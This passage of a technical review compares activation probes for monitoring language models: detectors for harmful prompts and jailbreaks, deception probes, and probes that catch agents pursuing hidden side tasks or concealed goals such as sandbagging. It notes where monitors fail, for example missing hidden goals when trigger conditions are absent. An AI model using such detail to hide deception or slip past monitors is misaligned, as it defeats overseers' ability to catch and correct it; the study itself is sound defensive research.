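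| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.643 | 0.898 |

Stacking the linear scores raises the AUROC by 0.013, and the 39 features add almost nothing more. Geometry-Lite's gain over the best single layer ranges from 0.005 on Gemma 27B to 0.028 on Qwen 1.7B. The gain shrinks as model size increases in the Llama family, from 0.022 at 1B to 0.006 at 70B, but it does not decline steadily in the Qwen models.

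Using more layers doesn't help by itself. The stacked class-mean scores draw on every layer and still do worse than one well-fitted layer.

These gains are about what the correlation formula predicts. Sim and Park report a d′ of 2.175 for the linear scores, averaged over the last third of the layers. The formula converts this to an AUROC of 0.938, close to the 0.933 they measured at the final layer. Raising AUROC from 0.941 to 0.954 requires increasing d′ by about 8%. Combining a large number of equally good layers would do that if their errors had a correlation of about 0.86. This estimate is rough because the layers aren't equally good and stacking doesn't weight them equally, but it is consistent with many layers holding near-copies of one signal.

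#### Recall at low false-positive rates

The improvement looks larger in recall. At a 3% false positive rate, Geometry-Lite catches 64.3% of harmful prompts and the best single layer catches 56.4%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points. The gain is 6.8 points at a 1% rate and 6.4 points at 5%.

Sim and Park point out that this advantage is larger than the gap in AUROC suggests. It doesn't require any special ability at strict thresholds, though. If the scores were normally distributed, AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.955 would imply recall gains of 7.5, 6.8 and 6.0 points at 1%, 3% and 5%, which are close to the measured gains. At strict thresholds, a small increase in separation moves many harmful prompts above the threshold. An AUROC gain of 0.014 may therefore be worth having in a monitor that already ranks well.

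The advantage is less reliable on difficult prompts. Before comparing methods, Sim and Park set aside a hard subset of three benchmarks, which consist of real users' prompts, human-labelled examples and preference data. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall on this subset was 48.4% for Geometry-Lite and 43.5% for the best single layer. At a 1% rate, recall was 20.0% for the best single layer, 18.7% for the stacked linear scores and 20.6% for Geometry-Lite, so combining layers made almost no difference.

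At that threshold, Geometry-Lite doubled recall on Llama 1B, from 13.4 to 26.8%, but halved it on Gemma 27B, from 25.8 to 12.2%. Each run had only about 400 hard test prompts, so at most four harmless ones could be flagged before the false positive rate passed 1%. With so few prompts determining the threshold, the runs could not detect a small gain or loss in recall.

Sim and Park also looked at the 30% of prompts about which the best single-layer probe was least certain. On these prompts, its AUROC was 0.758, while the stacked linear scores reached 0.827. This comparison is biased against the single-layer probe because they used its uncertainty to choose the prompts. But the final-layer probe reached only 0.761, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

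#### Position and movement

Sim and Park built Geometry-Lite mainly to find out what a multi-layer probe uses. It might use position (which side of the boundary the prompt is on at each layer, and how far away), movement (how the score changes from one layer to the next), or both. If movement mattered, a probe would need to process the layers in order, and averaging their scores would lose information.

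Position features alone did almost as well as the full set, with an AUROC of 0.954 against 0.955. Features that measure movement towards the harmful side reached 0.900 on their own, and features that describe the shape of the profile reached 0.851. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was only 4.7% as large for layer-to-layer changes as for the scores themselves. Adding the movement and shape features to the position features corrected 108 of 23,481 predictions but made 62 correct ones wrong.

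The recurrent network's 0.945 doesn't contradict this, even though the network takes only the changes between layers as input. Those changes add up to the last layer's activation minus the first layer's, so the network can reconstruct the prompt's position.

A harmful prompt thus tends to stay on the harmful side through many layers, so simple methods such as an average or a stacked sum already capture the signal. If each layer held a different part of the signal, stacking should have helped much more.

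#### Benchmarks left out of training

Combining layers helped more when the test prompts came from a benchmark that was absent from training. Geometry-Lite's average AUROC was then 0.056 above the best single layer's, four times the gain on familiar benchmarks. The gain varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark left out | Best single layer | Stacked class-mean scores | Stacked linear scores | Geometry-Lite |
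|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 | 0.974 |

WildJailbreak and DoNotAnswer account for nearly two-thirds of Geometry-Lite's average gain. The most extreme case is Qwen 1.7B on WildJailbreak, where the best single layer scored 0.600 and the stacked linear scores reached 0.905. The researchers had to choose the single layer using the other six benchmarks, and it was a poor choice for this one. A stacked probe doesn't depend on a single layer, which is probably its main advantage when the data change.

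The class-mean scores were the weakest on familiar benchmarks but matched the linear scores on unfamiliar ones, with an average of 0.889 for each. On the three hardest benchmarks, a version of Geometry-Lite with only the class-mean profile had an AUROC of 0.837, while the full version had 0.821. At a 5% false positive rate, the class-mean version caught 37.5% of harmful prompts and the full version caught 29.1%. A logistic probe adjusts its weights to whatever separates the training prompts, including quirks of those benchmarks. The class-mean scores use the difference between two averages, which is less able to fit such quirks.

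Sim and Park support this explanation by comparing class separation on new benchmarks with separation on the training prompts. On the three hardest benchmarks, the linear scores kept only 31% of their separation, while the class-mean projections kept 92%. The 31% figure exaggerates the effect of the new benchmark, because the linear probes had been fitted to the training prompts. Other figures in the paper allow a fairer comparison, using only unseen prompts from the three hardest benchmarks. On these, the linear scores had a d′ of 1.510 when training included those benchmarks and 1.204 when it did not, a loss of about 20%. The two d′ values pool the prompts somewhat differently, but most of the drop to 31% seems to come from moving to new prompts of any kind.

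### Probes for different kinds of deception

Combining layers helps little if all the probes were trained on the same narrow examples. An alternative is to vary the training data and keep the layer fixed. Natarajan and colleagues did this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, training one probe for each pair of honest and dishonest instructions. They wrote 23 pairs with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen cover types of deception from a psychological taxonomy, such as bluffing, evasion, concealment and forgery, and seven are controls that describe harmless behaviour. Another 34 pairs vary the wording of the basic instruction to be honest or deceptive.

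Over the ten test sets, the best all-round probe had an average AUROC 0.032 higher than the default probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Picking the best taxonomy probe for each set increased the gain to 0.108.

#### Why 0.108 is a ceiling

The second figure comes from an oracle, which chooses probes using the test results. A deployed monitor would have to choose a probe without labels and without knowing which test set an answer resembles.

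The highest of many measured scores tends to overstate that probe's true performance, because it is partly luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is realistic for a few hundred examples. The highest of the 16 would average about 0.75, a gain of 0.05 from noise alone. The real probes' errors are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

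Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the probes' ranking was due to luck. They split each test set in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and ranked it on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, and finished in the top three in 67%, so much of the ranking reflects real differences between the probes.

The choice of the best probe is less reliable for some of the largest gains. On a test set where the model sticks to an earlier lie about facts it knows, the best probe improved the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.727, the second-largest gain of the ten, but the probe rankings from the two halves of that set had a correlation of only 0.20. The choice was more stable on the set with the largest gain, lies told under pressure, where the same probe was best on nine of ten random splits.

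The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, accounts for 30% of the total improvement. Reversing the default probe's scores alone would have given 0.626, so much of the specialised probe's gain came from getting the direction right.

An example from the paper suggests why the default probe confused honesty with deception. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lying scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

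#### Choosing the probe in advance

A fairer test is to choose the probe based only on the type of deception. For each of 16 types, Natarajan and colleagues generated scenarios in which the model was told either to use that type of deception or to avoid it. The matching probe beat the default probe in 12 cases and ranked among the top three probes in 8, compared with the 3 expected from random ranking.

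This is encouraging, but the test was mild because instructions defined the behaviour in both the training and test data. Some of the highest scores are also weak evidence that matching helps. The matched probes reached 0.999 on evasion, 0.993 on hoaxes and 0.989 on forgery, but many other probes also did well on those types.

A selector would also have to be right fairly often to be worth building. If it found the best probe for 30% of the test sets and used the default for the rest, its average gain would be about 0.032, no more than the best all-round probe gives without a selector. A wrong choice could also be worse than the default. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and deploy probes for those. This is sensible for a known threat, such as sandbagging on a particular evaluation, but less useful against a scheming model,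 because its developers may not know what form its deception will take.

Probes trained on examples from each test set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A linear probe at the same layer can therefore do far better than the oracle's average of 0.797 if it has the right training data, although a probe trained on a test set's own examples can also exploit quirks of that set. Better training examples could still raise AUROC far more than better selection among the existing probes.

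#### Averaging the specialised probes

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes but didn't test it. The correlations between their probes give a rough idea of the gain to expect. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies form a cluster with an average correlation of 0.85. By the formula above, averaging six equally good probes with that correlation would raise class separation by only 7%. A second cluster of six, including the probes for bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, has an average correlation of 0.53, which would allow a gain of 28%.

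These correlations pool honest and deceptive answers from all the test sets, so they aren't quite the within-class correlations the formula needs. They do suggest that one or two probes from each cluster would work about as well as all 16. The counterfeiting probe differs from all the others and may be worth adding on its own.

### Flagging when any probe fires

Averaging is a poor way to combine specialised probes if each kind of lie raises the score of only one of them. Suppose eight probes have independent errors, and one kind of lie raises one probe's score by 2.5 standard deviations and leaves the other seven unchanged. Averaging cuts the separation from 2.5 standard deviations to 2.5/√8, or 0.88. At 1% false positives, the one probe that responds would catch 57% of these lies by itself, and the average would catch 7%.

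The obvious alternative is to raise an alarm whenever any probe crosses its threshold. No selector has to guess the type of lie. But each probe adds its own false alarms. If k independent probes each flag a share α of honest answers, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

For eight probes at 1% each, this is 7.7%. At a million honest answers a day, that means 77,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. To keep the total at 1%, each probe must flag no more than

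α = 1 − 0.99^(1/8) ≈ 0.13%

of honest answers. That moves each threshold from 2.33 to 3.02 standard deviations above the honest average. The probe that recognises the lie then catches 30% of cases instead of 57%. This is still far better than the 7% from averaging, but the seven probes that turned out to be irrelevant have cost nearly half of the recall.

The combined false-positive rate of real probes is usually lower than this, because correlated probes tend to flag the same honest answers. Eight identical probes would have a combined false-positive rate of 1%, the same as one. Correlation also limits the benefit of the any-probe rule, since probes that share false alarms usually share misses too.

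A researcher can account for the correlation by putting the scores on a common scale, taking the highest of the eight for each honest answer, and setting one threshold that 1% of those maxima exceed. This needs less data than setting eight separate thresholds at 0.13%, each exceeded by only one honest answer in 800. The honest answers must resemble those in deployment, though. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, and a threshold set on factual questions would not account for those false alarms.

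## Probes that read several layers at once

A probe can take the activations of several layers as one input, whereas averaging and stacking first reduce each layer to a single score. The joint probe can then use relations between layers that separate probes discard, but it has many more weights to fit at once.

### Joining layers into one vector

The simplest version is a linear concatenated-layer probe. If h₁, …, hₖ are the activations of one token at k layers, it computes

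score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + ⋯ + wₖ·hₖ + b

The probe has a separate weight vector for each layer, plus one constant, b. For six layers of a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, it has 6 × 4,096 + 1 = 24,577 parameters.

Six separate linear probes on the same layers have 24,582 parameters, so the two designs are almost the same size. They differ in how training sets the weights. A per-layer ensemble or a linear stacked probe computes

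v₁(u₁·h₁ + b₁) + ⋯ + vₖ(uₖ·hₖ + bₖ)

where training fits each direction uⱼ to layer j alone. The concatenated probe can reproduce any score of this form by setting wⱼ = vⱼuⱼ and adding up the constants. It can also use directions that would be worthless on their own layer, which separate training would never find.

For example, suppose the two coordinates from the earlier deletion example are on different layers, with s + n (signal plus noise) at layer 20 and n alone at layer 10. A probe at layer 20 has an AUROC of 0.92, but one at layer 10 does no better than guessing because n is unrelated to lying, so stacking the two scores gains nothing. A concatenated probe can subtract the layer-10 coordinate from the layer-20 coordinate, which leaves s and separates the classes perfectly.

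This kind of subtraction suits the residual stream because the activation at layer 20 is the activation at layer 10 plus the updates from layers 11 to 20. With weights w on layer 20 and −w on layer 10, the layer 10 activation cancels and the score is w times the sum of those updates. But in Sim and Park's experiments on harmful prompts, the changes between layers added almost nothing to the scores themselves.

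Activations can be much larger at some layers than at others. When layers are joined, a penalty on large weights favours the layers with larger activations, because they need only small weights. Scaling each layer first avoids this. The extra weights also make it easier to overfit, since a linear probe with more weights than training examples can often separate them even when there is no signal. The score is still a weighted sum, so the probe can't detect a mismatch between a belief represented at one layer and an assertion represented at another.

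### A concatenated probe in a production system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use linear probes to protect Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information out of a model despite its safeguards. Their probe can read one layer or several layers joined together. It produces a score at every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

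The training labels apply to whole conversations, which makes token-by-token scoring harder to learn. If a harmful answer begins with three harmless sentences, labelling every token as harmful would teach the probe to flag harmless text. To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one stray high score doesn't get the whole answer flagged. They also weight the loss towards the tokens that matter most for the label. The probe did much worse without these two changes.

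In the full system, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate fine-tuned language model. In a trial on production traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. It used 40 times less compute than a language model that checks every conversation, and 8 times less than a two-stage system without probes. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that running the system takes about 1% extra compute.

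These gains come from the whole system, including the new training loss and the second-stage classifier, so they can't be credited to joining layers. They show that a linear probe on internal activations can be useful at scale. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a separate classifier catch partly different attacks and work better together than either does alone. Two detectors that work so differently are more likely than probes on neighbouring layers to make different mistakes.

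### How much the extra layers add

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, compared single-layer and multi-layer probes on records of AI agents using software tools. Some records are unsafe because they contain openly harmful content. Others are unsafe because an action doesn't fit the conversation, as when a user asks an agent to review an invoice and it pays the invoice instead. The researchers passed each record through a frozen language model and fitted three kinds of classifier to its activations:

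- The single probe is logistic regression on one layer, chosen on validation data.
- The ensemble averages the scores of several fitted probes.
- The multi-layer readout picks the most salient coordinates at each layer and combines them across layers.

The third option keeps several coordinates from each layer, whereas stacking keeps one score per layer. It still has far fewer inputs than full concatenation, which uses every coordinate of every layer.

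Jiao and Anderson measured performance by macro-F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items assigned to the class that belong there) and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes. Guessing at random on balanced data gives about 50%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, benchmark left out of training |
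|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe | 80.7% | 81.6% | 62.6% |
| Ensemble | 85.4% | 85.1% | 63.3% |
| Multi-layer readout | 86.2% | 85.4% | 65.7% |

The multi-layer readout and the ensemble both beat the single probe by about four or five points when the test benchmark also appears in training. The multi-layer readout beats the ensemble by only 0.8 points on Qwen and 0.3 on Llama, and the 95% intervals extend about 1.7 points either way. Averaging therefore gave most of the gain from combining probes.

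In *Agent Safety from Within*, the multi-layer readout's lead over the single probe shrank from 5.5 to 3.1 points on benchmarks left out of training. Sim and Park found the opposite pattern, with combining layers helping four times as much on unfamiliar benchmarks. The 3.1-point lead also depends heavily on one benchmark, ASSEBench, where the multi-layer readout scored 84.3%, the single probe 73.5% and the ensemble 72.9%. The single probe beat the multi-layer readout on two of the other five benchmarks. The strongest of three existing safety classifiers averaged 61.1%, so all three probes had only a modest advantage over it on unfamiliar data.

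#### Varying only the number of layers

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, provides a more direct test. SingProbe joins the activations of several layers and passes them through a small attention network. At every token it scores the intent of the user's request, the safety of the response and the risk that the response contains a hallucination (a made-up or unsupported claim). The team trained versions that read one, two, three, five and eight layers, keeping the design and training method the same.

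| Task | One layer | Three layers | Across all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response safety, AUROC | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.965 to 0.968 |
| Response safety while streaming, AUROC | 0.977 | 0.982 | – |
| Hallucination, AUROC | 0.775 | 0.796 | up to 0.799, with eight layers |

The scores for the user's intent barely changed either, ranging from 0.956 to 0.958. Hallucination detection improved most, and probes reading three layers achieved nearly all of the gain. AUROCs close to 1 leave little room for improvement, so it helps to convert them into class separation, using the formula for normally distributed scores. Going from one layer to three increased separation by about 10% for hallucinations and 2% for response safety.

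The one-layer version reads the final layer, which is probably a weak baseline. Jiao and Anderson found that the signal for unsafe tool use peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end of the network, and Boxo and colleagues saw a similar but slight decline for deceptive arguments. If hallucinations follow the same pattern, a probe on one middle layer might match a probe on three layers spread across the network. The SingProbe comparison doesn't include a probe on one middle layer, so the gain could come from combining layers or just from including a better one. Adding layers also gives the probe more parameters, which could explain some of the improvement.

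Changing the training loss made a larger difference than adding layers. The Ant Group team compared several losses using the same language model, training data and three-layer design. Average AUROC on three streaming benchmarks was 0.974 with a loss that treats all tokens equally, 0.988 with a reproduction of Cunningham and colleagues' loss, and 0.989 with SingProbe's own loss. SingProbe's loss therefore added about 0.015, while adding two layers to the final-layer version added 0.006 in the streaming test.

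### Attention across layers

A concatenated linear probe applies the same weights to every answer. Attention allows the weights to depend on the answer. It is the mechanism transformers use to move information between tokens, and a probe can use it to move information between layers:

1. The probe multiplies each layer's activation by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector z, and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer.
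2. From each z it computes three more vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v.
3. For each pair of layers i and j, it computes the product qᵢ·kⱼ, scales it, and converts the products for layer i into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds the weighted average of the values to zᵢ, so that the vector for layer i now includes information from the other layers.

In the third step, a layer's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its scaled product. If three layers have products of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A different answer gives different products and could put most of the weight on another layer.

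Choosing which layer to use for each answer is useful when the best layer varies between answers. Suppose lies about the model itself raise a probe's score at layer 20 by two standard deviations and don't affect its score at layer 40, while lies about science raise the score at layer 40 by the same amount and don't affect layer 20. If the noise at the two layers is independent, averaging the scores gives an AUROC of 0.84 for either kind of lie. A probe that used layer 20 for questions about the model and layer 40 for questions about science would reach 0.92. It would have to distinguish the two kinds of question using the activations, and its training data would need enough examples of both.

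*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh et al., 2025) describes CLAP, a probe that runs a small transformer over the layers at a single token position. Many other probes use attention across the tokens at a fixed layer. The axial probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues uses attention across both tokens and layers.

### The FIBS study

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe trained on the same dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them end in a statement that is false according to information the model should have. In most of the data, a careful reader could tell from the transcript itself whether the statement is true, for instance by checking the result of a tool call.

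About three-quarters of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The final reply is a lie if it is "Yes" after a false answer or "No" after a true one. The data contains all four combinations, so neither the truth of the first answer nor the word in the reply reveals the label by itself. As in the earlier example of belief and assertion, a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared its reply with its earlier answer.

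All four probes read the same six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Their sizes below are for a model with a width of 4,096, such as Qwen3.5-397B:

| Probe | How it combines six layers | Tokens it reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages six separate scores | Last token | 24,582 |
| MLP ensemble | Averages six separate scores | Last token | 6,294,534 |
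| Early-fusion covariance | Joins the layers at each token | Last user and assistant turns | 3,178,881 |
| Axial | Attention across layers | Last user and assistant turns | 7,347,969 |

#### The early-fusion covariance probe

This probe first scales the activations from each of the six layers to a common size and concatenates them, which gives 24,576 numbers per token for a model of width 4,096. A learned matrix compresses these to 64 features, and the probe averages each feature over the tokens.

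A second learned matrix produces another 64 features per token, and the probe measures how these vary together. If gₜ is the vector of features at token t and ḡ is its average over n tokens, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is positive if features i and j tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. For example, suppose two features both alternate between +1 and −1 from token to token. Their covariance is +1 if they always match and −1 if they always differ. Each feature averages zero either way, so a probe given only the averages could not distinguish the two cases.

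Each feature can draw on any of the six layers, so the covariance can relate a pattern at one layer to a pattern at another. The probe adjusts the covariance matrix for stability, takes its square root, and computes 256 learned summaries of the result. A linear classifier then scores these summaries together with the 64 averages. The calculation doesn't use the order of the tokens.

#### The axial probe

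The axial probe is a small transformer that keeps the activations in a grid of tokens and layers. It reduces the activation in each cell to 256 numbers and processes the grid in four rounds. In each round, attention first moves information between tokens at the same layer, where each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. Attention then moves information between layers at the same token. A small nonlinear network processes the vectors after each step. The final score comes from an extra row that gathers information from all six layers.

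Splitting attention into two steps reduces computation. With 100 tokens and six layers there are 600 cells, and attending across all of them at once would require 360,000 comparisons. Comparing tokens within each layer takes 60,000, and comparing layers within each token takes another 3,600. Information from an early token at one layer can still reach a later token at another layer, but only through an intermediate cell.

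### Results on AI agents

SHADE-Arena and BashArena are benchmarks in which AI agents carry out tasks using software tools. In some runs, the agent's instructions include a hidden second task that the user didn't ask for. A monitor scores each step and should give higher scores once the agent starts the hidden task. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 700 SHADE-Arena runs for each of nine models, and 3,140 BashArena runs for the largest model in each of three families.

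After each step, they asked the model a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the reply themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and subtracted one probe score from the other. This cancels the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

The best probe on SHADE-Arena had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, the covariance probe reached 0.980 and the best text monitor 0.976 for the same agent. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the covariance probe flagged 73% of the relevant BashArena steps and that text monitor flagged 35%. The covariance probe's recall was 66% and 92% on the other two agents.

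These results support using activations, but they don't establish that a complex probe is necessary. On the larger models in SHADE-Arena, all four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. There, both joint probes scored 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider in BashArena, where the joint probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 for all three versions of the question and the ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85.

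Recall at a strict threshold shows larger and less consistent differences. At a 1% false-positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the probes caught these shares of the relevant steps:

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Nano | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 18.7% | 16.1% | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP ensemble | 23.2% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Early-fusion covariance | 3.2% | 32.9% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
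| Axial | 9.0% | 38.6% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

One of the two joint probes had the highest recall of the four probes on seven of the nine models, including all five Qwen models. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, however, the linear ensemble caught about 50% more steps than either joint probe, with less than 1% as many parameters. The researchers set each threshold on the same honest steps they used to measure false positives, so the false-positive rate would probably be somewhat different in deployment.

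More training data and a more specific question also improved the results. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving with all of the roughly 153,000 training transcripts. On BashArena, a more specific question about a hidden side task raised the linear ensemble's AUROC on Kimi K3 by up to 0.12, which is more than the gap between the linear and joint probes on the same model in SHADE-Arena.

### Why the joint probes did better on Kimi K3

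Besides combining layers differently, the joint probes read every token in the last user and assistant turns, while the ensembles read only the last token. In the agent tests, the extra tokens are mostly the dozen or so words of the added question, but the model's attention allows the activation at each of those tokens to include information from the whole transcript.

None of the four probes reads six layers jointly at one token, or several tokens at one layer, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage on Kimi K3 comes from the layers, the tokens or both. A study could separate these effects by training the same type of probe on the last token and on the whole turn, each at one layer and at six layers. SingProbe's comparison, which changed only the number of layers, suggests that extra layers alone may add little, but it used other models and tasks.

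The number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage, because the MLP ensemble has about twice as many as the covariance probe. Nonlinearity may explain part of it. The MLP ensemble reads the same token and layers as the linear ensemble, but scored 0.05 higher on Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena. The joint probes scored another 0.04 above the MLP ensemble.

Kimi K3 also keeps its earlier written reasoning in the text that the probes read, while the main results for the other models use text without it. To test whether this explains the difference in results, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for the Nemotron models, and the joint probes still had no advantage on those models.

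The ensembles might also have done better with more careful training. For the linear probes, the researchers tried four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. On validation data from Qwen3.5-397B, the loss fell from 0.620 at the lowest rate to 0.339 at the highest, and was still falling at the top of the range. Logistic regression has a single minimum loss, so fully trained probes should have reached nearly the same loss at every reasonable rate. The final probes trained for up to six passes through the data instead of one, which would have made up some of the difference.

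The researchers chose the MLP probes' training settings on Qwen and reused them for every other model. On Kimi K3, those settings gave an average validation AUROC of 0.917 across the six layers, while the best settings tried gave 0.946. The MLP ensemble was therefore weaker on Kimi K3 than it could have been, and part of its gap to the joint probes may come from the settings rather than its design. On the same validation data, the joint probes scored above 0.998 and depended much less on the settings.

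### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran three tests in which the text alone does not show whether a statement is a lie. In the first, they found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint intended to change its answer. The probe had to detect whether the answer matched the model's original belief. Both joint probes consistently beat both ensembles. The models' own relative probabilities of admitting and denying also did well. On the larger models, they matched the axial probe, with both close to the maximum score.

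The second test used false statements by Chinese models on politically sensitive subjects. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so combining layers jointly had no practical advantage. Joint designs seem most useful when separate probes could be substantially more accurate.

The third was the hidden-goal test described earlier, on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The probe was trained only on the FIBS transcripts, so it could not have learned which model had which goal.

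The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models with goals related to gender, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The probe has 7.6 million parameters on this model, but its median AUROC was no better than that from comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying, which needs no training.

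Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the AUROC of 0.63 may reflect what the model believed rather than a failure of the probe. The model might underperform at mathematics without representing this as one of its goals when asked about it. To test this, they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation before the question, and the AUROC rose to 0.93. This is consistent with their explanation, but the example also makes the task easier because it is evidence that the denial is false. A probe trained on contradictions within a transcript should do better when the transcript contains one.

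A related result comes from a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. When its instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe separated false denials of this goal from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the false ones at a 2% false-positive rate. When the instructions identified the user as on the free tier, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and recall at the same false-positive rate fell to 2%. The weights were identical in both cases, but training had kept the model's free-tier behaviour close to that of the original model. A probe for knowing falsehoods may therefore miss a hidden goal whenever the conditions that activate the goal are absent, regardless of how many layers the probe reads.

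## Nonlinear probes on a single layer

The joint probes in the FIBS study were nonlinear and also read several layers, so some of their advantage on Kimi K3 may have come from nonlinearity alone. A nonlinear probe on one layer can detect combinations of features that a linear probe cannot. In most published comparisons, though, it performs only slightly better than a well-trained linear probe, and choosing a better layer or improving the training data often helps as much.

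### A case that defeats every linear probe

The smallest example has two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1. As in the earlier example, a is +1 when the model believes a claim, and b is +1 when it asserts the claim. The answer is honest when the product ab is +1 and a lie when it is −1.

| a | b | Answer | Linear score | Absolute value of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Honest | w₁ + w₂ | 2 |
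| −1 | −1 | Honest | −(w₁ + w₂) | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | Lie | w₁ − w₂ | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | Lie | −(w₁ − w₂) | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, the linear scores of both classes are symmetric around zero. A lie is then as likely to score above an honest answer as below it, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

The last column separates the classes perfectly, and two hidden units are enough to compute it. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the features and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Adding ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b) gives the absolute value of a + b. ReLU(a + b) alone reaches an AUROC of only 0.75, because it is zero for honest denials as well as for lies.

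A linear probe can beat guessing if the rows are not equally common. Suppose 80% of the lies deny something the model believes, and 20% assert something it disbelieves. The score a − b is 2 for the denials, −2 for the false assertions and 0 for honest answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. On a test set with the proportions reversed, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.2.

The language model may also do the nonlinear step itself. Each transformer layer has its own hidden units, which can compute ab and add it to the residual stream, so a linear probe on a later layer can replace a nonlinear probe on an earlier one.

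A linear probe may also work better on an earlier layer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and MLP probes on every layer of 25 language models to predict a word's dictionary form and its grammatical inflection. Linear probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers but did worse in later ones. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, their accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3. The MLP probes declined less, so they were most useful at the layers where linear probes did poorly. For inflection, both kinds of probe scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in most languages.

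The word-identity result is less certain than the one for inflection. Li and Subramani write that MLPs improved accuracy in all six languages they tested, but in their analysis of the gap between the probes, linear probes are ahead by 0.2 to 0.5. If the MLPs did do worse, the reason might be that they had to distinguish thousands of words using only 64 hidden units.

### MLP probes

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

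score = v·ReLU(Uh + c) + b

where h is the activation, U is a matrix with one row of weights for each hidden unit, c holds the units' constants, v weights their outputs and b is a final constant. Without ReLU, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum of the coordinates of h.

An MLP probe with m hidden units on an activation of width d has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters. With d = 4,096 and m = 256, the size Hollinsworth and colleagues used at each layer of their MLP ensemble, it has 1,049,089 parameters, while a linear probe on the same layer has 4,097. The loss of an MLP probe can also have many local minima, so training from different random starting weights can produce different probes.

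MLP probes were an early choice for detecting falsehoods. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their probe as having three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers, from the 16th to the 32nd, of two 32-layer models. To check that it had learned more than the facts of particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

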